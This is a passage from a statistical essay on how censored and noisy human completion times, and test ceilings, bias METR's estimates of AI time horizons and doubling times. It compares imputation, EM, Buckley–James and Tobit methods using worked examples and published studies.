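Conditional-mean imputation also requires an assumption about how much people's times vary. In its March 2026 study of modelling choices, METR estimated that the natural logarithms of different people's times on the same task have a standard deviation of 0.78, which corresponds to a factor of about 2.2. If these logarithms follow a normal distribution and the analyst starts with the average of the two successes, 2.8 hours, the expected time for someone who passes the limit is 11.5 hours. Including that time raises the average of all three to 4.5 hours. The higher average in turn raises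 the third person's expected time, so the analyst repeats the calculation until the numbers stop changing.

| Treatment of the timeout | Value entered for the third person | Task length | Predicted success of a model with a 4-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop it | None | 2.8 hours | 59% |
| Record it at the limit | 8 hours | 4.0 hours | 50% |
| Impute the conditional mean | 12.7 hours | 4.7 hours | 46% |

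The last column uses the simplified curve p = h / (h + t). On the same curve, a model that solves such tasks half the time has a horizon of 2.8 hours under METR's treatment and 4.7 hours under imputation, which is 65% longer.

The assumed spread matters less here than it did for the fixed ceilings, because two of the three times in the average are known. Raising the standard deviation from 0.78 to 1.05 increases the filled-in time from 12.7 to 16 hours, but the task length only from 4.7 to 5.0 hours. If all three people had timed out, however, the calculation would never converge, because every round would raise the average again. Only an expert's estimate would then put an upper limit on the length.

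If the third person had instead quit after one hour, the same method would fill in 3.4 hours and estimate the task's length at 3.0 hours. That is close to METR's 2.8, so early quitters hardly change the estimate if they quit for reasons unrelated to their progress. If they quit because they were stuck, 3.4 hours could be far too short.

### Why levels move and slopes mostly do not

METR's curve depends on the difference log h − log t. Suppose METR's recorded lengths are all k times the true ones. Multiplying the horizon h by k as well leaves every predicted probability unchanged, so the best-fitting horizon is exactly k times as long for every model. The trend becomes

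log₂ h = (a + log₂ k) + b × (release date).

As with a token budget that costs every model equally, the slope b doesn't change.

If the error grows steadily with length, so that each true doubling of task length appears in the data as s doublings, the slope becomes s × b and the measured doubling time is the true one divided by s. With s = 0.9, progress looks 10% slower than it is.

An error that affects only long tasks will mainly change the horizons of models that can do long tasks. Older models fail those tasks whether METR rates them at 10 hours or 20, so their fitted horizons barely change. The next table shows the effect of each kind of error on a trend in which the true horizon quadruples every year, assuming that each horizon shifts by the same factor as the rated lengths of the tasks near it.

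| Year | True horizon | All lengths 30% too short | Each doubling recorded as 0.9 doublings | Lengths above 8 hours recorded at half, but at least 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 minutes | 10.5 minutes | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 1 | 1 hour | 42 minutes | 52 minutes | 1 hour |
| 2 | 4 hours | 2.8 hours | 3.0 hours | 4 hours |
| 3 | 16 hours | 11.2 hours | 10.6 hours | 8 hours |
| Doubling time of the fitted line | 6 months | 6 months | 6.7 months | 7.1 months |

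In the last column, the horizon quadruples in each of the first two years and then only doubles. An analyst would wrongly conclude that growth had recently slowed. If experts had overestimated the long tasks instead, the same trend would seem to accelerate.

For forecasts, an error in the slope is much worse than an error in the level. Kwa and colleagues start from the 39-minute horizon of o1, an OpenAI model, and a doubling time of 218 days. At that rate, the horizon would reach one working month (167 hours) 4.8 years after o1's release. Halving every horizon would delay that date by 0.6 years, while a doubling time twice as long would delay it by 4.8 years.

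Dropping people who time out produces an error in the estimated completion time that grows with task length. This happens, for example, if completion times vary as much as METR estimates and everyone either finishes within eight hours or is cut off.

| Median time people would need | Share who finish within 8 hours | Geometric mean of successful times |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 99.6% | 0.99 hours |
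| 3 hours | 90% | 2.6 hours |
| 10 hours | 39% | 4.6 hours |
| 20 hours | 12% | 5.5 hours |

A 20-hour task and a 10-hour task would look almost the same. If METR had timed all its long tasks this way, progress beyond a few hours would look much slower than it was. But METR's limit wasn't completely strict, and most of its longest tasks have estimated lengths, which this mechanism doesn't affect.

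Those estimates may have the opposite bias. The HCAST contributor suspects that timed tasks, which tend to be easier, look too short and that estimated tasks, which tend to be harder, look too long. Together these errors would make the trend too steep. But the forecasts hardly changed when the contributor removed the estimated tasks and refitted METR's original data. One likely explanation is that the models of early 2025 failed most of those tasks, so their exact lengths didn't matter. The contributor warned that this might not hold for later models, and by 2026 models were solving many of the estimated tasks.

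On SWE-bench Verified, the error in estimated completion times varied widely with task length. Annotators had sorted the benchmark's software repairs by how long an engineer familiar with the code would need. METR converted the shortest category, under 15 minutes, to 3.9 minutes per task, but its contractors' times on four such tasks had a geometric mean of 32.9 minutes. For the category from one to four hours, METR's figure was 120 minutes and the contractors' was 132. Compared with the contractors' times, the annotators' estimates were therefore about eight times too short for easy tasks and nearly right for hard ones.

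These figures roughly predict the effect on the trend. From easy to hard tasks, the contractors' times rise by 2 doublings and the annotators' by 4.9, so horizons based on the annotators' times should grow about 2.5 times as fast. For models released in 2024, METR's tasks gave a doubling time of 143 days, so SWE-bench Verified should give about 58 days. Kwa and colleagues found around 70. The prediction rests on only six timed tasks, so the match is partly luck, but using the annotators' times clearly shortens the doubling time.

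METR argues that its main trend is fairly safe from such errors because its task lengths span a factor of roughly 10,000, or about 13 doublings. If the error in task length grew steadily from zero at one end of that range to a factor of two at the other, the slope would change by only about 8%. The same error has a larger effect over shorter periods. METR's estimates for GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5 are only 6.5 doublings apart, so a factor of two across that gap would change the slope by 15%. According to METR's note, Tom Cunningham, a colleague of the note's author, pointed out that METR could be misjudging how much progress accelerated in 2025 because most of the long tasks have no measured times.

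The agents' results can't show these errors directly. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how a task's difficulty for AI changes with human time and found almost no increase between 2 and 30 minutes. A model's horizon can therefore rise from 3 to 30 minutes with far less improvement than it needs to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The same success rates could occur because METR's recorded times in that range are poor or because tasks that take people 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI.

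### The November 2026 reanalysis

METR's fit treats each task length as exactly known. In the LessWrong reanalysis, ErnestScribbler treated the lengths as uncertain because they are based on few attempts, ignore failures and are sometimes guesses. The reanalysis included this uncertainty in its estimates of the time horizons and the doubling time.

Counting the failed attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%, which is about a third to a half of a doubling, or two and a half to four months of progress at METR's long-run rate. The increase is smaller than the 65% in the worked example, where a third of the attempts timed out at the limit, but METR's data also include tasks that everyone finished and people who quit early.

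The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. This fits the derivation above. Even if the 28% increase applied to GPT-4 and the 47% increase to Claude Opus 4.5, the gap between them would widen only from 6.5 to 6.7 doublings, making the trend about 3% steeper. For comparison, when METR revised its task suite in January 2026, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days. Which tasks METR includes seems to affect the slope more than how it treats people who fail them.

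In the reanalysis, including the uncertainty about human times widened the confidence intervals of the horizons by 14%. That figure covers only errors that differ from task to task and partly cancel out. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, far more than the failed attempts do. METR could make such an error by hiring faster or slower contractors.

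Stronger contractors may have worked on the harder tasks, a bias that might change the doubling time but that ErnestScribbler could not test. This is plausible, since Kwa and colleagues say they tried to match people to suitable tasks. Hard tasks would then look too short compared with easy ones, and METR would be underestimating the newest models in particular. If the contractors' speed advantage grew steadily with task length, reaching a factor of two across the range from GPT-4's horizon to that of Claude Opus 4.5, true growth would be about 15% faster than measured. To test for this, an analyst would need to know who attempted which task, so as to compare the same person's speed with other people's. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data.

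### Noise in the task lengths

Random errors can also bias estimated task lengths. METR's March 2026 study estimates that 80% of individual timed attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that 80% of expert estimates fall within a factor of four. METR concludes that it has probably overestimated the lengths of most of the longest tasks in its suite.

A task can end up at the top of the list because it is very long or because someone overestimated it, and very long tasks are rare. Suppose the true lengths centre on one hour and their natural logarithms have a standard deviation of 1.7, while the errors in expert estimates have a standard deviation of 1.05 on the same scale, which is METR's figure. An estimate's logarithmic distance from the centre should then shrink to 1.7² / (1.7² + 1.05²) = 0.72 of its original size, so the best guess for a task estimated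 at 16 hours is 7.4 hours.

To estimate how noise in the task lengths affects horizons, METR used simulation-extrapolation (SIMEX). It added more random noise to the lengths, refitted the success curves on 200 simulated datasets for each noise level, and measured how the horizons changed. It then extended this relationship backwards to estimate the horizons without noise. For Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest model in the study, the estimate fell by 36%, from about 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes.

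That figure is very uncertain. When METR added as much noise as it thinks the data already contain, the effect on Opus 4.6's horizon ranged from nothing to a 150% increase. The correction also depends on the slope of the fitted curve. When all models had to share one slope, the correction lowered the horizon by only 6%, although that horizon was already shorter before the correction. METR says it can't rule out a true reduction anywhere between 0% and 60% for frontier models.

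As another check, METR capped every task length at eight hours. This lowered the horizons of recent models by 10% to 15% and had less effect on older ones. Some horizons stayed above eight hours, which METR takes as a sign that they aren't caused by gross overestimates of the lengths of long tasks. This is weak evidence, because once no task is longer than eight hours, any horizon above that is extrapolated from the fitted curve. The cap also treats a 30-hour task as an 8-hour one, which is the same mistake as recording a timed-out attempt as if it had finished at the time limit.

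Correcting for noise lowers the estimated horizon, while counting failed attempts raises it. If the 28% to 47% increase from counting failures also applied to Opus 4.6, combining it with the SIMEX correction for noise would leave the model's horizon 6% to 18% below METR's figure. But the two corrections aren't independent, because a task that many people fail has fewer successful times to average, which makes the estimate of its length noisier.

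Counting failures raises the whole trend line, while the SIMEX correction made little difference to any model before Claude Opus 4.5. Lowering Opus 4.6's time horizon by 36% without changing the older models removes about 0.65 doublings from the end of the line. That is roughly two months of progress at the 89-day doubling time METR estimates for the period since 2024.

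## Filling in capability values in a regression on release date

Correcting the task lengths changes the estimate of a model's time horizon, but if a model is too capable for the test to measure, we have only a lower bound on its horizon. This matters for METR's second regression, which regresses log horizon on release date, because the outcome is censored for those models. Replacing each censored value with its correct conditional mean would not bias the slope, but those means depend on the slope, which the regression is supposed to estimate.

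### Why the right averages leave the slope unchanged

Write Y for the base-2 logarithm of a model's horizon, x for its release date and c for the ceiling on the same scale, and suppose the true trend is E[Y | x] = a + bx. Conditional-mean imputation replaces each censored Y with

m(x) = E[Y | Y > c, x].

Call the completed value Y*. At any given date, some models are below the ceiling and keep their values, while the rest all get m(x). The average is therefore

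E[Y* | x] = P(Y ≤ c | x) × E[Y | Y ≤ c, x] + P(Y > c | x) × m(x).

The right-hand side is the ordinary average of Y at that date, worked out in two groups, so it equals a + bx. Least squares then computes the slope as

b̂ = Σ (xᵢ − x̄) Y*ᵢ / Σ (xᵢ − x̄)².

This is a weighted sum of the outcomes, and the weights depend only on the release dates. Replacing each Y*ᵢ with its average, a + bxᵢ, gives exactly b.

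The proof doesn't assume a normal distribution or a large sample. The ceiling can differ between models, provided that censoring is noninformative once the date is known. With a censored explanatory variable, the comparable result held only in large samples, and the imputation model had to leave out the regression's outcome. Here the imputation model has to include the regression's explanatory variable, the release date. *Regression with Censored Data* (Miller and Halpern, 1982) gives this identity as the basis of the Buckley–James method, described below.

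### Nine releases and an eight-hour ceiling

Suppose a developer releases nine models at quarter-year intervals. On the true trend line, the base-2 logarithm of the horizon in hours rises from −2 (15 minutes) to 4 (16 hours) over two years. That is 3 doublings a year, or a doubling time of four months. The models' deviations from the line are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5. The test can't measure beyond 8 hours, which is 3 on this scale.

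The first five releases are almost certain to be measurable. The table shows the other four.

| Years since first release | Value on the true line | Chance of exceeding the ceiling | Average if the ceiling is recorded | Correct filled-in value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 1.75 | 0.6% | 1.75 | 3.16 |
| 1.5 | 2.50 | 16% | 2.46 | 3.26 |
| 1.75 | 3.25 | 69% | 2.90 | 3.50 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 98% | 3.00 | 4.03 |

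The filled-in values come from the formula for a normal distribution given earlier, with the line's value as the mean. At 1.75 years, 31% of possible models fall below the ceiling and average 2.68, while the other 69% are filled in as 3.50. Together they average 3.25, which is the line's value at that date.

| Treatment of censored models | Expected slope (doublings a year) | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
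| Record the ceiling | 2.66 | 4.5 months |
| Drop them | 2.85 | 4.2 months |
| Fill in the correct conditional mean | 3.00 | 4.0 months |

These figures are averages over many repetitions, and the one for dropping assumes many releases at each date. The slope from any single set of nine releases would differ from these averages by chance.

Recording the ceiling in place of a higher true value pulls down the later end of the fitted line. Tornede, Bengs and Hüllermeier (2021), in *Machine Learning for Online Algorithm Selection under Censored Feedback*, explain the mechanism for computer programs stopped at a time limit. They use the same kind of model, in which a logarithm follows a straight line with normally distributed scatter. If the true value is 4, the recorded ceiling is 3 and the fitted line passes through 3.8, least squares penalises the line for missing 3, although 3.8 is much closer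 to the true value.

Dropping the censored models does less damage here, but it still selects on the outcome, so at 1.75 years the only models left are those weaker than expected for their release date. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, fits a trend to METR's horizons and omits any model above 16 hours, following METR's own fitting rule. An analyst who instead discarded every release after a chosen date, measured or not, would avoid the bias as long as the trend is straight. However, keeping only the first six of the nine releases would nearly double the standard error of the slope compared with measuring all nine.

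### Imputing from the trend being estimated

The filled-in values in the table use the true line and the true scatter, which an analyst fitting a trend doesn't know.

The usual way around this is to guess the line, fill in the censored values from the guess, refit, and repeat. Schmee and Hahn proposed such a procedure in 1979. *Neural Model-based Optimization with Right-Censored Observations* (Eggensperger, Haase and colleagues, 2020) describes each round as fitting a model to the current data, then replacing each censored value with the mean of the predicted normal distribution truncated at the bound. The rounds continue until the values converge or the analyst reaches a set limit.

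Suppose the analyst of the nine releases starts by recording the ceiling and knows the scatter is 0.5. On average, the rounds go as follows.

| Round | Value filled in for the last release | Slope after refitting |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 3.00 | 2.66 |
| 1 | 3.64 | 2.88 |
| 2 | 3.88 | 2.95 |
| 3 | 3.97 | 2.98 |
| 4 | 4.00 | 2.99 |

Each round removes roughly three fifths of the remaining error, so the slope approaches 3. *On a Simple Estimation Procedure for Censored Regression Models* (1993) proves more generally that iterative least squares converges geometrically to a single, consistent estimate if the distribution of the scatter is known and a regularity condition holds.

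The circularity limits what the imputed points can tell us, though it doesn't invalidate the procedure. The procedure puts the last release at 4.03 because the line passes through 4 at that date, so the point lies almost exactly on the line. A reader of the finished chart could take this as confirmation of the trend. According to *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026), METR reports an R² of 0.98 for its original trend and treats it as strong evidence of exponential growth. If some of the points behind such an R² were imputed from a straight line, they would raise it regardless of what those models could really do.

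### Estimating the spread as well

The analyst usually has to estimate the scatter too, but mean imputation removes it among the censored models. At two years, the true values above the ceiling have a variance of 0.22 and the filled-in values have none, so the scatter estimated from the completed data will be too small.

The EM (expectation–maximisation) algorithm corrects this. Dempster, Laird and Rubin, in *Maximum Likelihood from Incomplete Data via the EM Algorithm*, presented it as a general method for incomplete data and listed censored data among its applications. It alternates between two steps, as Schmee and Hahn's procedure does, but the first step fills in the terms of the log-likelihood instead of the missing values themselves. For a normal distribution those terms include Y² as well as Y, and

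E[Y² | Y > c] = m² + Var(Y | Y > c).

Squaring the imputed mean gives only m². The EM algorithm adds the missing variance for every censored case, so the new estimate of the spread is

σ² = (1/n) × (Σ (Y*ᵢ − fitted valueᵢ)² + Σ Var(Yᵢ | Yᵢ > c)),

where the second sum covers only the censored models. With a = (c − μ)/σ and λ = φ(a)/(1 − Φ(a)), each variance is σ²(1 + aλ − λ²).

*Parameter Estimation from Censored Samples using the Expectation-Maximization Algorithm* (Park and Lee, 2012) applies the algorithm to ten measurements whose three largest values are censored. The seven known values have a mean of 1.70 and a standard deviation of about 0.06. After about ten rounds, the algorithm converged to a mean of 1.742 and a standard deviation of 0.079. It converged to the same estimates from a deliberately poor starting guess of 0 for the mean and 1 for the standard deviation.

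For the nine releases, leaving out the correction has little effect on the slope. In large samples, the estimated slope settles at 2.99 instead of 3.00, and the estimated scatter at about 0.46 instead of 0.5. The error in the scatter grows as more models pass the ceiling, because each adds a point almost on the line. With another year of releases on the same trend, the completed data would have a standard deviation around the line of only 0.39, even if the analyst started from the correct averages.

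### Borrowing the scatter of earlier models

Buckley and James (1979) dropped the assumption of a normal distribution in *Linear-Regression with Censored Data*. Their method uses the residuals, the distances of the observations from the current fitted line, to estimate how far a censored value probably lies above its bound.

Suppose the first seven releases are measured and have residuals of −0.7, −0.4, −0.2, 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. The last two releases exceed the ceiling of 3. The line passes through 3.25 at the eighth release, so that release's residual is above 3 − 3.25 = −0.25. Five of the measured residuals are larger than that, and they average 0.22, so the analyst fills in 3.25 + 0.22 = 3.47.

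The ninth release has a line value of 4 and a residual known only to be above −1. All seven measured residuals are above −1, so all of them enter the average. The Kaplan–Meier estimator weights them unequally to account for the eighth release, whose residual is known only to be above −0.25. Each of the two residuals below −0.25 gets a weight of 1/8, and each of the five above it gets 0.15. The weighted average is 0.03, which makes the filled-in value 4.03. Both filled-in values are close to the normal-theory values of 3.50 and 4.03. The analyst then refits the line, recalculates the residuals and repeats the process.

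When a fixed ceiling cut off human completion times, the data could not show the tail above it. The ceiling here is also the same for every model, but the trend line rises, so the distance between the line and the ceiling changes with release date. The scatter of older, measurable models around the line can therefore be used to estimate the scatter of newer ones. This works only if the scatter has stayed the same over time and the line continues straight past the ceiling, and the censored models cannot confirm either assumption.

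Miller and Halpern note that the procedure can loop between several answers instead of converging, though the analyst can average the answers if they are close together. If the largest residual is censored, the analyst has to treat it as measured. Li, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Estimation and Variable Selection for the Accelerated Failure Time Model*, recast the method as a form of EM. They warn that its squared errors are a poor choice when the scatter has heavy tails or outliers, and replace them with measures that give extreme cases less influence. In a capability trend, an outlier could be a small, cheap model released alongside a flagship.

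Miller and Halpern tried the method on data from 157 heart transplant patients, 55 of whom were still alive when the data ended. They regressed the base-10 logarithm of survival time on age and a measure of tissue mismatch. Treating the living patients as if they had died on the last day gave a slope of −0.007 per year of age. One round of imputation changed the slope to −0.013, and the final estimate was −0.015. Using the lower bound as the survival time had therefore cut the estimated effect of age by about half.

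The survivors were disproportionately young, much as models beyond a test's ceiling are disproportionately new. An alternative method, which sets censored outcomes to zero and inflates the others to compensate, wrongly estimated from these data that older patients lived longer. Miller and Halpern conclude that censored cases can tilt a fitted line the wrong way if they are spread unevenly along it. The Buckley–James method does not require them to be spread evenly.

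### Wrong averages

The proof applies only when the conditional means are correct. The next table shows the results for the nine releases when the analyst makes various mistakes in a single round of imputation but otherwise uses the true line and scatter.

| What the analyst fills in | Value at 1.75 years | Value at 2 years | Expected slope | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct conditional means | 3.50 | 4.03 | 3.00 | 4.0 months |
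| One value for all dates, from a pooled normal distribution | 4.05 | 4.05 | 3.10 | 3.9 months |
| The average in hours, converted to a logarithm | 3.55 | 4.11 | 3.03 | 4.0 months |
| Means based on a scatter of 1 | 3.90 | 4.29 | 3.13 | 3.8 months |
| Means based on a scatter of 0.25 | 3.32 | 4.00 | 2.96 | 4.0 months |

The nine releases have an overall mean capability of 1 and a standard deviation of 2. If the analyst ignores release dates and assumes a normal distribution, every model above the ceiling gets the same value, 4.05. This is about right for the last release but far too high for the earlier ones above the ceiling. The estimated slope is too steep because most of the affected releases are in the later half of the period.

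A better estimate of the pooled average doesn't solve the problem. The true average of all models above the ceiling is 3.76, and filling that in gives a slope of 2.98. The error is small only because the trend has barely passed the ceiling. If the same trend continued for one more year under the same ceiling, the correct pooled average would be 5.21, and giving it to every censored model would make the newest models all appear equally capable and lower the slope to 2.73.

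**Averaging on the wrong scale.** Averaging in hours and then taking the logarithm gives too high a value, as it did for task lengths. When the predicted value is well above the ceiling, the excess is σ² × ln 2 / 2, where σ is the scatter in doublings. A scatter of 0.5 gives an excess of 0.09 doublings, which is too small to matter much, but the excess grows with the square of the scatter and would reach 0.78 doublings at 1.5.

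**Assuming the wrong scatter.** A larger assumed scatter produces higher filled-in values because it allows for values further above the ceiling. The table understates this error for anyone who repeats the imputation, because values that are too high steepen the line, and the steeper line then produces still higher values. The same feedback corrected the slope after a bad starting point, but here it increases the error. If the analyst keeps the scatter at 1 and repeats the imputation until the slope settles, the slope rises from 3.13 to 3.20.

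None of these errors changes the doubling time estimated from the nine releases by more than about a week. Recording the ceiling is worse than any of them. Imputation errors stay fairly small while only the last two or three releases are censored, provided those releases follow the same trend as the measured models.

### An acceleration above the ceiling

Now suppose growth speeds up from 3 to 5 doublings a year after the release at 1.5 years, so the doubling time falls from 4 months to 2.4. The line is at 2.5 at that release, just below the ceiling, and the last two releases have expected values of 3.75 and 5, or about 13 and 32 hours.

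The test records both as more than 8 hours, as it probably would have without the acceleration. An analyst who imputes from the old trend fills in 3.50 and 4.03, which gives an expected slope of 3.05. Repeating the imputation until the slope stops changing raises it only to about 3.1. A straight line fitted to the true values would have a slope of 3.37. It would also hide the bend, but a plot would show the last two points pulling away from the line, whereas the imputed points lie close to theirs.

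The procedure is working as designed. It assumes one straight line, and almost all the information about that line comes from models released before the change. The chance that both of the last two releases exceed the ceiling is 68% under the old trend and 93% under the new one, so seeing both exceed it favours acceleration by a factor of only 1.4, which is very weak evidence.

A slowdown would be easier to detect. If growth had fallen to one doubling a year at the same point, the last two expected values would be 2.75 and 3, and the chance of both exceeding the ceiling would be 15%. Two censored releases are thus more than four times as likely under the old trend as under that slowdown. Lower bounds can show that progress has not stalled, but they provide very little information about how much it has sped up.

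More flexible curves don't help much with capability trends. In the heart transplant data, Miller and Halpern found that adding a squared term for age gave a much better fit, after they left out five patients who had died within ten days. Estimated survival rose until about age 31 and then fell, which the straight line had concealed. They could see the curve because the data included deaths at nearly every age. A capability trend has no measured horizons beyond a test's ceiling, so its shape there would depend on the formula the analyst chose. This matters because many people want to use capability trends to detect a recent acceleration.

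### How precise the slope appears

The standard error that regression software reports is too small here, as it was with an imputed explanatory variable. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* points out that METR's second regression already treats every estimated horizon as if it were the true one. The regression would therefore treat an imputed value as no less certain than the rest.

For the nine releases, large-sample formulas give the following standard errors, taking the scatter as known when working out the true uncertainty.

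| Situation | Standard error of the slope |
|---|---|
| All nine horizons measured | 0.26 |
| Reported by the software after imputation | 0.24 |
| True uncertainty after imputation | 0.31 |

The software reports more precision than the analyst would have had with no ceiling. The imputed points lie close to the line because the line determined their values, but the software treats them as observations, so the scatter looks smaller. The reported 95% interval for the doubling time runs from about 3.5 to 4.7 months, when it should run from 3.3 to 5.0. Neither interval allows for an acceleration beyond the ceiling.

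Filling in random draws from the tail instead of its average would restore the missing scatter. The software would then report about 0.26, as if all nine models had been measured. That is still too low because the draws come from an estimated line. Buckley and James recommend calculating the variance from the uncensored observations alone. Miller and Halpern say this formula lacks a firm theoretical basis but gives sensible results in simulations. Resampling is another option, as it was for an imputed explanatory variable, but with nine releases some samples would contain hardly any recent ones.

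### Evidence from solver runtimes

Computer scientists have used this kind of imputation on real data for years. They use features of a logic or scheduling problem to predict how long a solver, a program that searches for answers, will take. They stop very long runs at a cutoff, so the regression's outcome is right-censored, as in a capability trend.

In *Run2Survive*, Tornede, Wever and colleagues (2020) used 26 collections of such runs, in which 7% to 73.5% of them had reached the cutoff. They warn that filling in the cutoff as the runtime of a stopped run makes runtimes look too short, that dropping the stopped runs gives overoptimistic models, and that imputation can cause strong bias where most of the data are censored. They then tested how several existing methods for choosing the fastest solver performed under different treatments of the stopped runs.

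Three of the methods did best with the cutoff as the filled-in value. A fourth did better with ten times the cutoff, a conventional penalty for failing to finish. Dropping the stopped runs was the worst option. Tornede and colleagues also tried filling in truncated-normal means, calculated by Schmee and Hahn's procedure, for one regression method, but this did not improve its median performance.

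Conditional means did poorly here, but the task was to pick a solver. A method that ranks the solvers correctly will pick the right one even if its predicted times are badly wrong. A capability trend also depends on the size of the differences between models. In the nine-release example, entering ten times the ceiling (80 hours, or 6.32 on the logarithmic scale) for every censored model would give a slope of 4.05 and a doubling time of three months, a larger error than any in the earlier tables.

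Studies that measure prediction error are more relevant, and imputation does better in them. Hutter, Hoos and Leyton-Brown (2013) found in *Bayesian Optimization With Censored Response Data* that filling in truncated-normal means gave substantially lower errors than dropping stopped runs or treating them as finished. Eggensperger and colleagues compared four treatments using neural networks and standard mathematical test functions with randomly placed limits. The table gives the typical prediction error for two of the functions, at the heaviest and lightest censoring they tried.

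| Function and censoring | Bounds treated as measurements | Censored cases dropped | Schmee–Hahn imputation | Censored likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branin, heaviest | 62.6 | 33.6 | 31.5 | 28.6 |
| Branin, lightest | 24.6 | 15.1 | 14.0 | 8.2 |
| Camel, heaviest | 31.9 | 25.5 | 24.2 | 23.6 |
| Camel, lightest | 15.3 | 18.0 | 11.7 | 8.7 |

Imputation beat both simple treatments in all four rows. A censored likelihood, which uses the bound without filling in a number, did better still. On two other functions, the last three treatments were nearly indistinguishable. Eggensperger and colleagues argue that imputation can distort a model because it handles the censoring separately from the fitting. Imputation is also slower, since five rounds require training five models.

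Tornede and colleagues object that a normal distribution doesn't suit runtimes, which have heavy tails. The objection is weaker for log runtimes, because a normal distribution of logarithms has a heavy tail once converted back to seconds. *Efficient Benchmarking of Algorithm Configuration Procedures via Model-Based Surrogates* (2017) uses log runtimes on data in which 11% to 38% of runs are censored, repeating the imputation for up to ten rounds. METR also fits its trend to logarithms, but a few dozen models are too few to establish how heavy-tailed the scatter around the trend is.

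*Algorithm Runtime Prediction* (2012) has the most direct test of imputation beyond a fixed limit. The researchers took runs whose true length they knew, pretended to have stopped them earlier, and compared the predictions with the real runtimes. With one cutoff for all runs, imputation gave unbiased predictions only up to about twice the cutoff. The researchers note that a factor of two is small when runtimes vary by orders of magnitude. The filled-in values also clustered just above the cutoff, which made the predictions overconfident.

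A factor of two would extend the usable range of a test with a 16-hour ceiling to 32 hours, which is about three months of progress at METR's recent doubling time of 89 days. The limit is partly due to using random forests for prediction, which average values from their training data and so can't continue a trend upwards. A straight line would keep assigning higher values to newer models, but the censored data couldn't be used to tell when those values had become wrong.

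Imputation worked much better when the cutoff varied from one problem to another, because some long runs then finished and revealed the shape of the tail. The researchers therefore recommend varying the cutoff. An evaluator could similarly give a sample of recent models a harder test to measure at least some horizons above the old ceiling.

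## Methods that use the bound without filling in a number

Imputation produces a number for each censored model because ordinary least squares requires one. Several other methods use the bound "more than eight hours" directly. To compare them, suppose the nine releases had the following results under the eight-hour ceiling: the first seven have horizons of 22, 15 and 33 minutes, then 1.5, 2.7, 3.5 and 4.8 hours, and the last two exceed 8 hours. On the base-2 logarithmic scale, the seven measured values are −1.45, −2.00, −0.85, 0.55, 1.45, 1.80 and 2.25.

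A line fitted to these seven alone happens to have exactly the true slope of 3 doublings a year, or a doubling time of 4.0 months. With the scatter known to be 0.5, the slope's 95% interval is 2.26 to 3.74 doublings a year, or a doubling time of 3.2 to 5.3 months.

### The censored likelihood

A likelihood measures how probable the data would be under a given line. For a measured model, it uses the height of the normal curve at the observed value. For a censored model, it uses the probability of exceeding the ceiling. If μᵢ = a + bxᵢ is the line's value at model i's release date, the log-likelihood is

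Σ log[φ((Yᵢ − μᵢ)/σ) / σ] + Σ log Φ((μᵢ − c)/σ),

where the first sum covers the measured models and the second covers the censored ones. This is the Tobit model, named after the economist James Tobin. The analyst needs the release dates, the measured values and the ceiling, and chooses the a, b and σ that maximise the sum.

The next table shows what the last release contributes for different positions of the line. The final column shows what that contribution would be, relative to a perfect fit, if METR had measured the release's horizon at 16 hours.

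| Line's value at the last release | Chance of exceeding 8 hours | Log-likelihood, censored | Log-likelihood, measured at 16 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 2.3% | −3.78 | −8 |
| 8 hours | 50% | −0.69 | −2 |
| 16 hours | 97.7% | −0.02 | 0 |
| 32 hours | 99.997% | 0.00 | −2 |
| 64 hours | Almost 100% | 0.00 | −8 |

Unlike an exact measurement, which penalizes fitted lines that are too high or too low, a bound penalizes only lines that are too low. Once a line is well above the ceiling, raising it further does not change the penalty.

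For the nine releases, the likelihood peaks at 3.12 doublings a year, or a doubling time of 3.9 months, with a 95% interval from 2.49 to 3.80. Adding the two bounds to the seven measured models raised the lower end of the interval by 0.23 and the upper end by only 0.06. The bounds made slow trends less plausible but did almost nothing to rule out fast ones. The assumption that the new models follow the same straight line as the old ones is what limits the slope from above.

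If the analyst lets growth change after the release at 1.5 years, as in the earlier acceleration example, there is no longer an upper limit on recent growth. The chance that both later models exceed the ceiling rises from 15% at one doubling a year to nearly 100% at ten, and stays there at faster rates. The two bounds therefore rule out recent growth below about one doubling a year, at the usual 95% level, but are consistent with any higher rate.

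Repeated conditional-mean imputation gives the same slope, 3.12, when the scatter is known. This is because, at the peak of the likelihood, each censored model has the same effect on the fitted line as a measurement at its conditional mean would. Here those means are 12.0 and 18.2 hours. The likelihood gives a better interval, since regression software applied to the imputed data would report 2.66 to 3.57 doublings a year, which is too narrow.

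### Where the Tobit model fails

The Tobit model assumes a straight-line trend, normally distributed scatter of constant size around it, and a correctly placed ceiling. *A multiplier bootstrap score test for Tobit specification* (2026) recommends testing these assumptions before drawing conclusions from the model, but such a test has little power with only nine releases.

If a faulty answer key caps a benchmark's scores below the ceiling that the analyst enters, the likelihood treats every capped score as a measurement. *Analysis of change in patient-reported outcome measures with floor and ceiling effects*, a simulation study of health questionnaires, stresses that the Tobit model needs a true ceiling just beyond the questionnaire's range. It found that a simple Tobit model did not correct for ceiling effects in an analysis of change scores, and recommends using a questionnaire without a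 ceiling where possible.

Heavy censoring makes these methods less reliable even when their assumptions hold. In *Tobit regression for modeling mean survival time*, Gong and Schaubel simulated groups of 100 and 250 patients, using a version of the model that also allows for patients who leave a study at random times. The 95% intervals contained the true value about as often as they should when the researchers observed 53% of the deaths, but too rarely when they observed only 40% or 20%. With no measured values, the likelihood has no peak, because a higher line always fits at least as well. *Scalable Variable Selection and Model Averaging for Latent Regression Models* (2025) proves that a Bayesian Tobit fit with a certain kind of uninformative prior exists only if the data include at least two uncensored observations.

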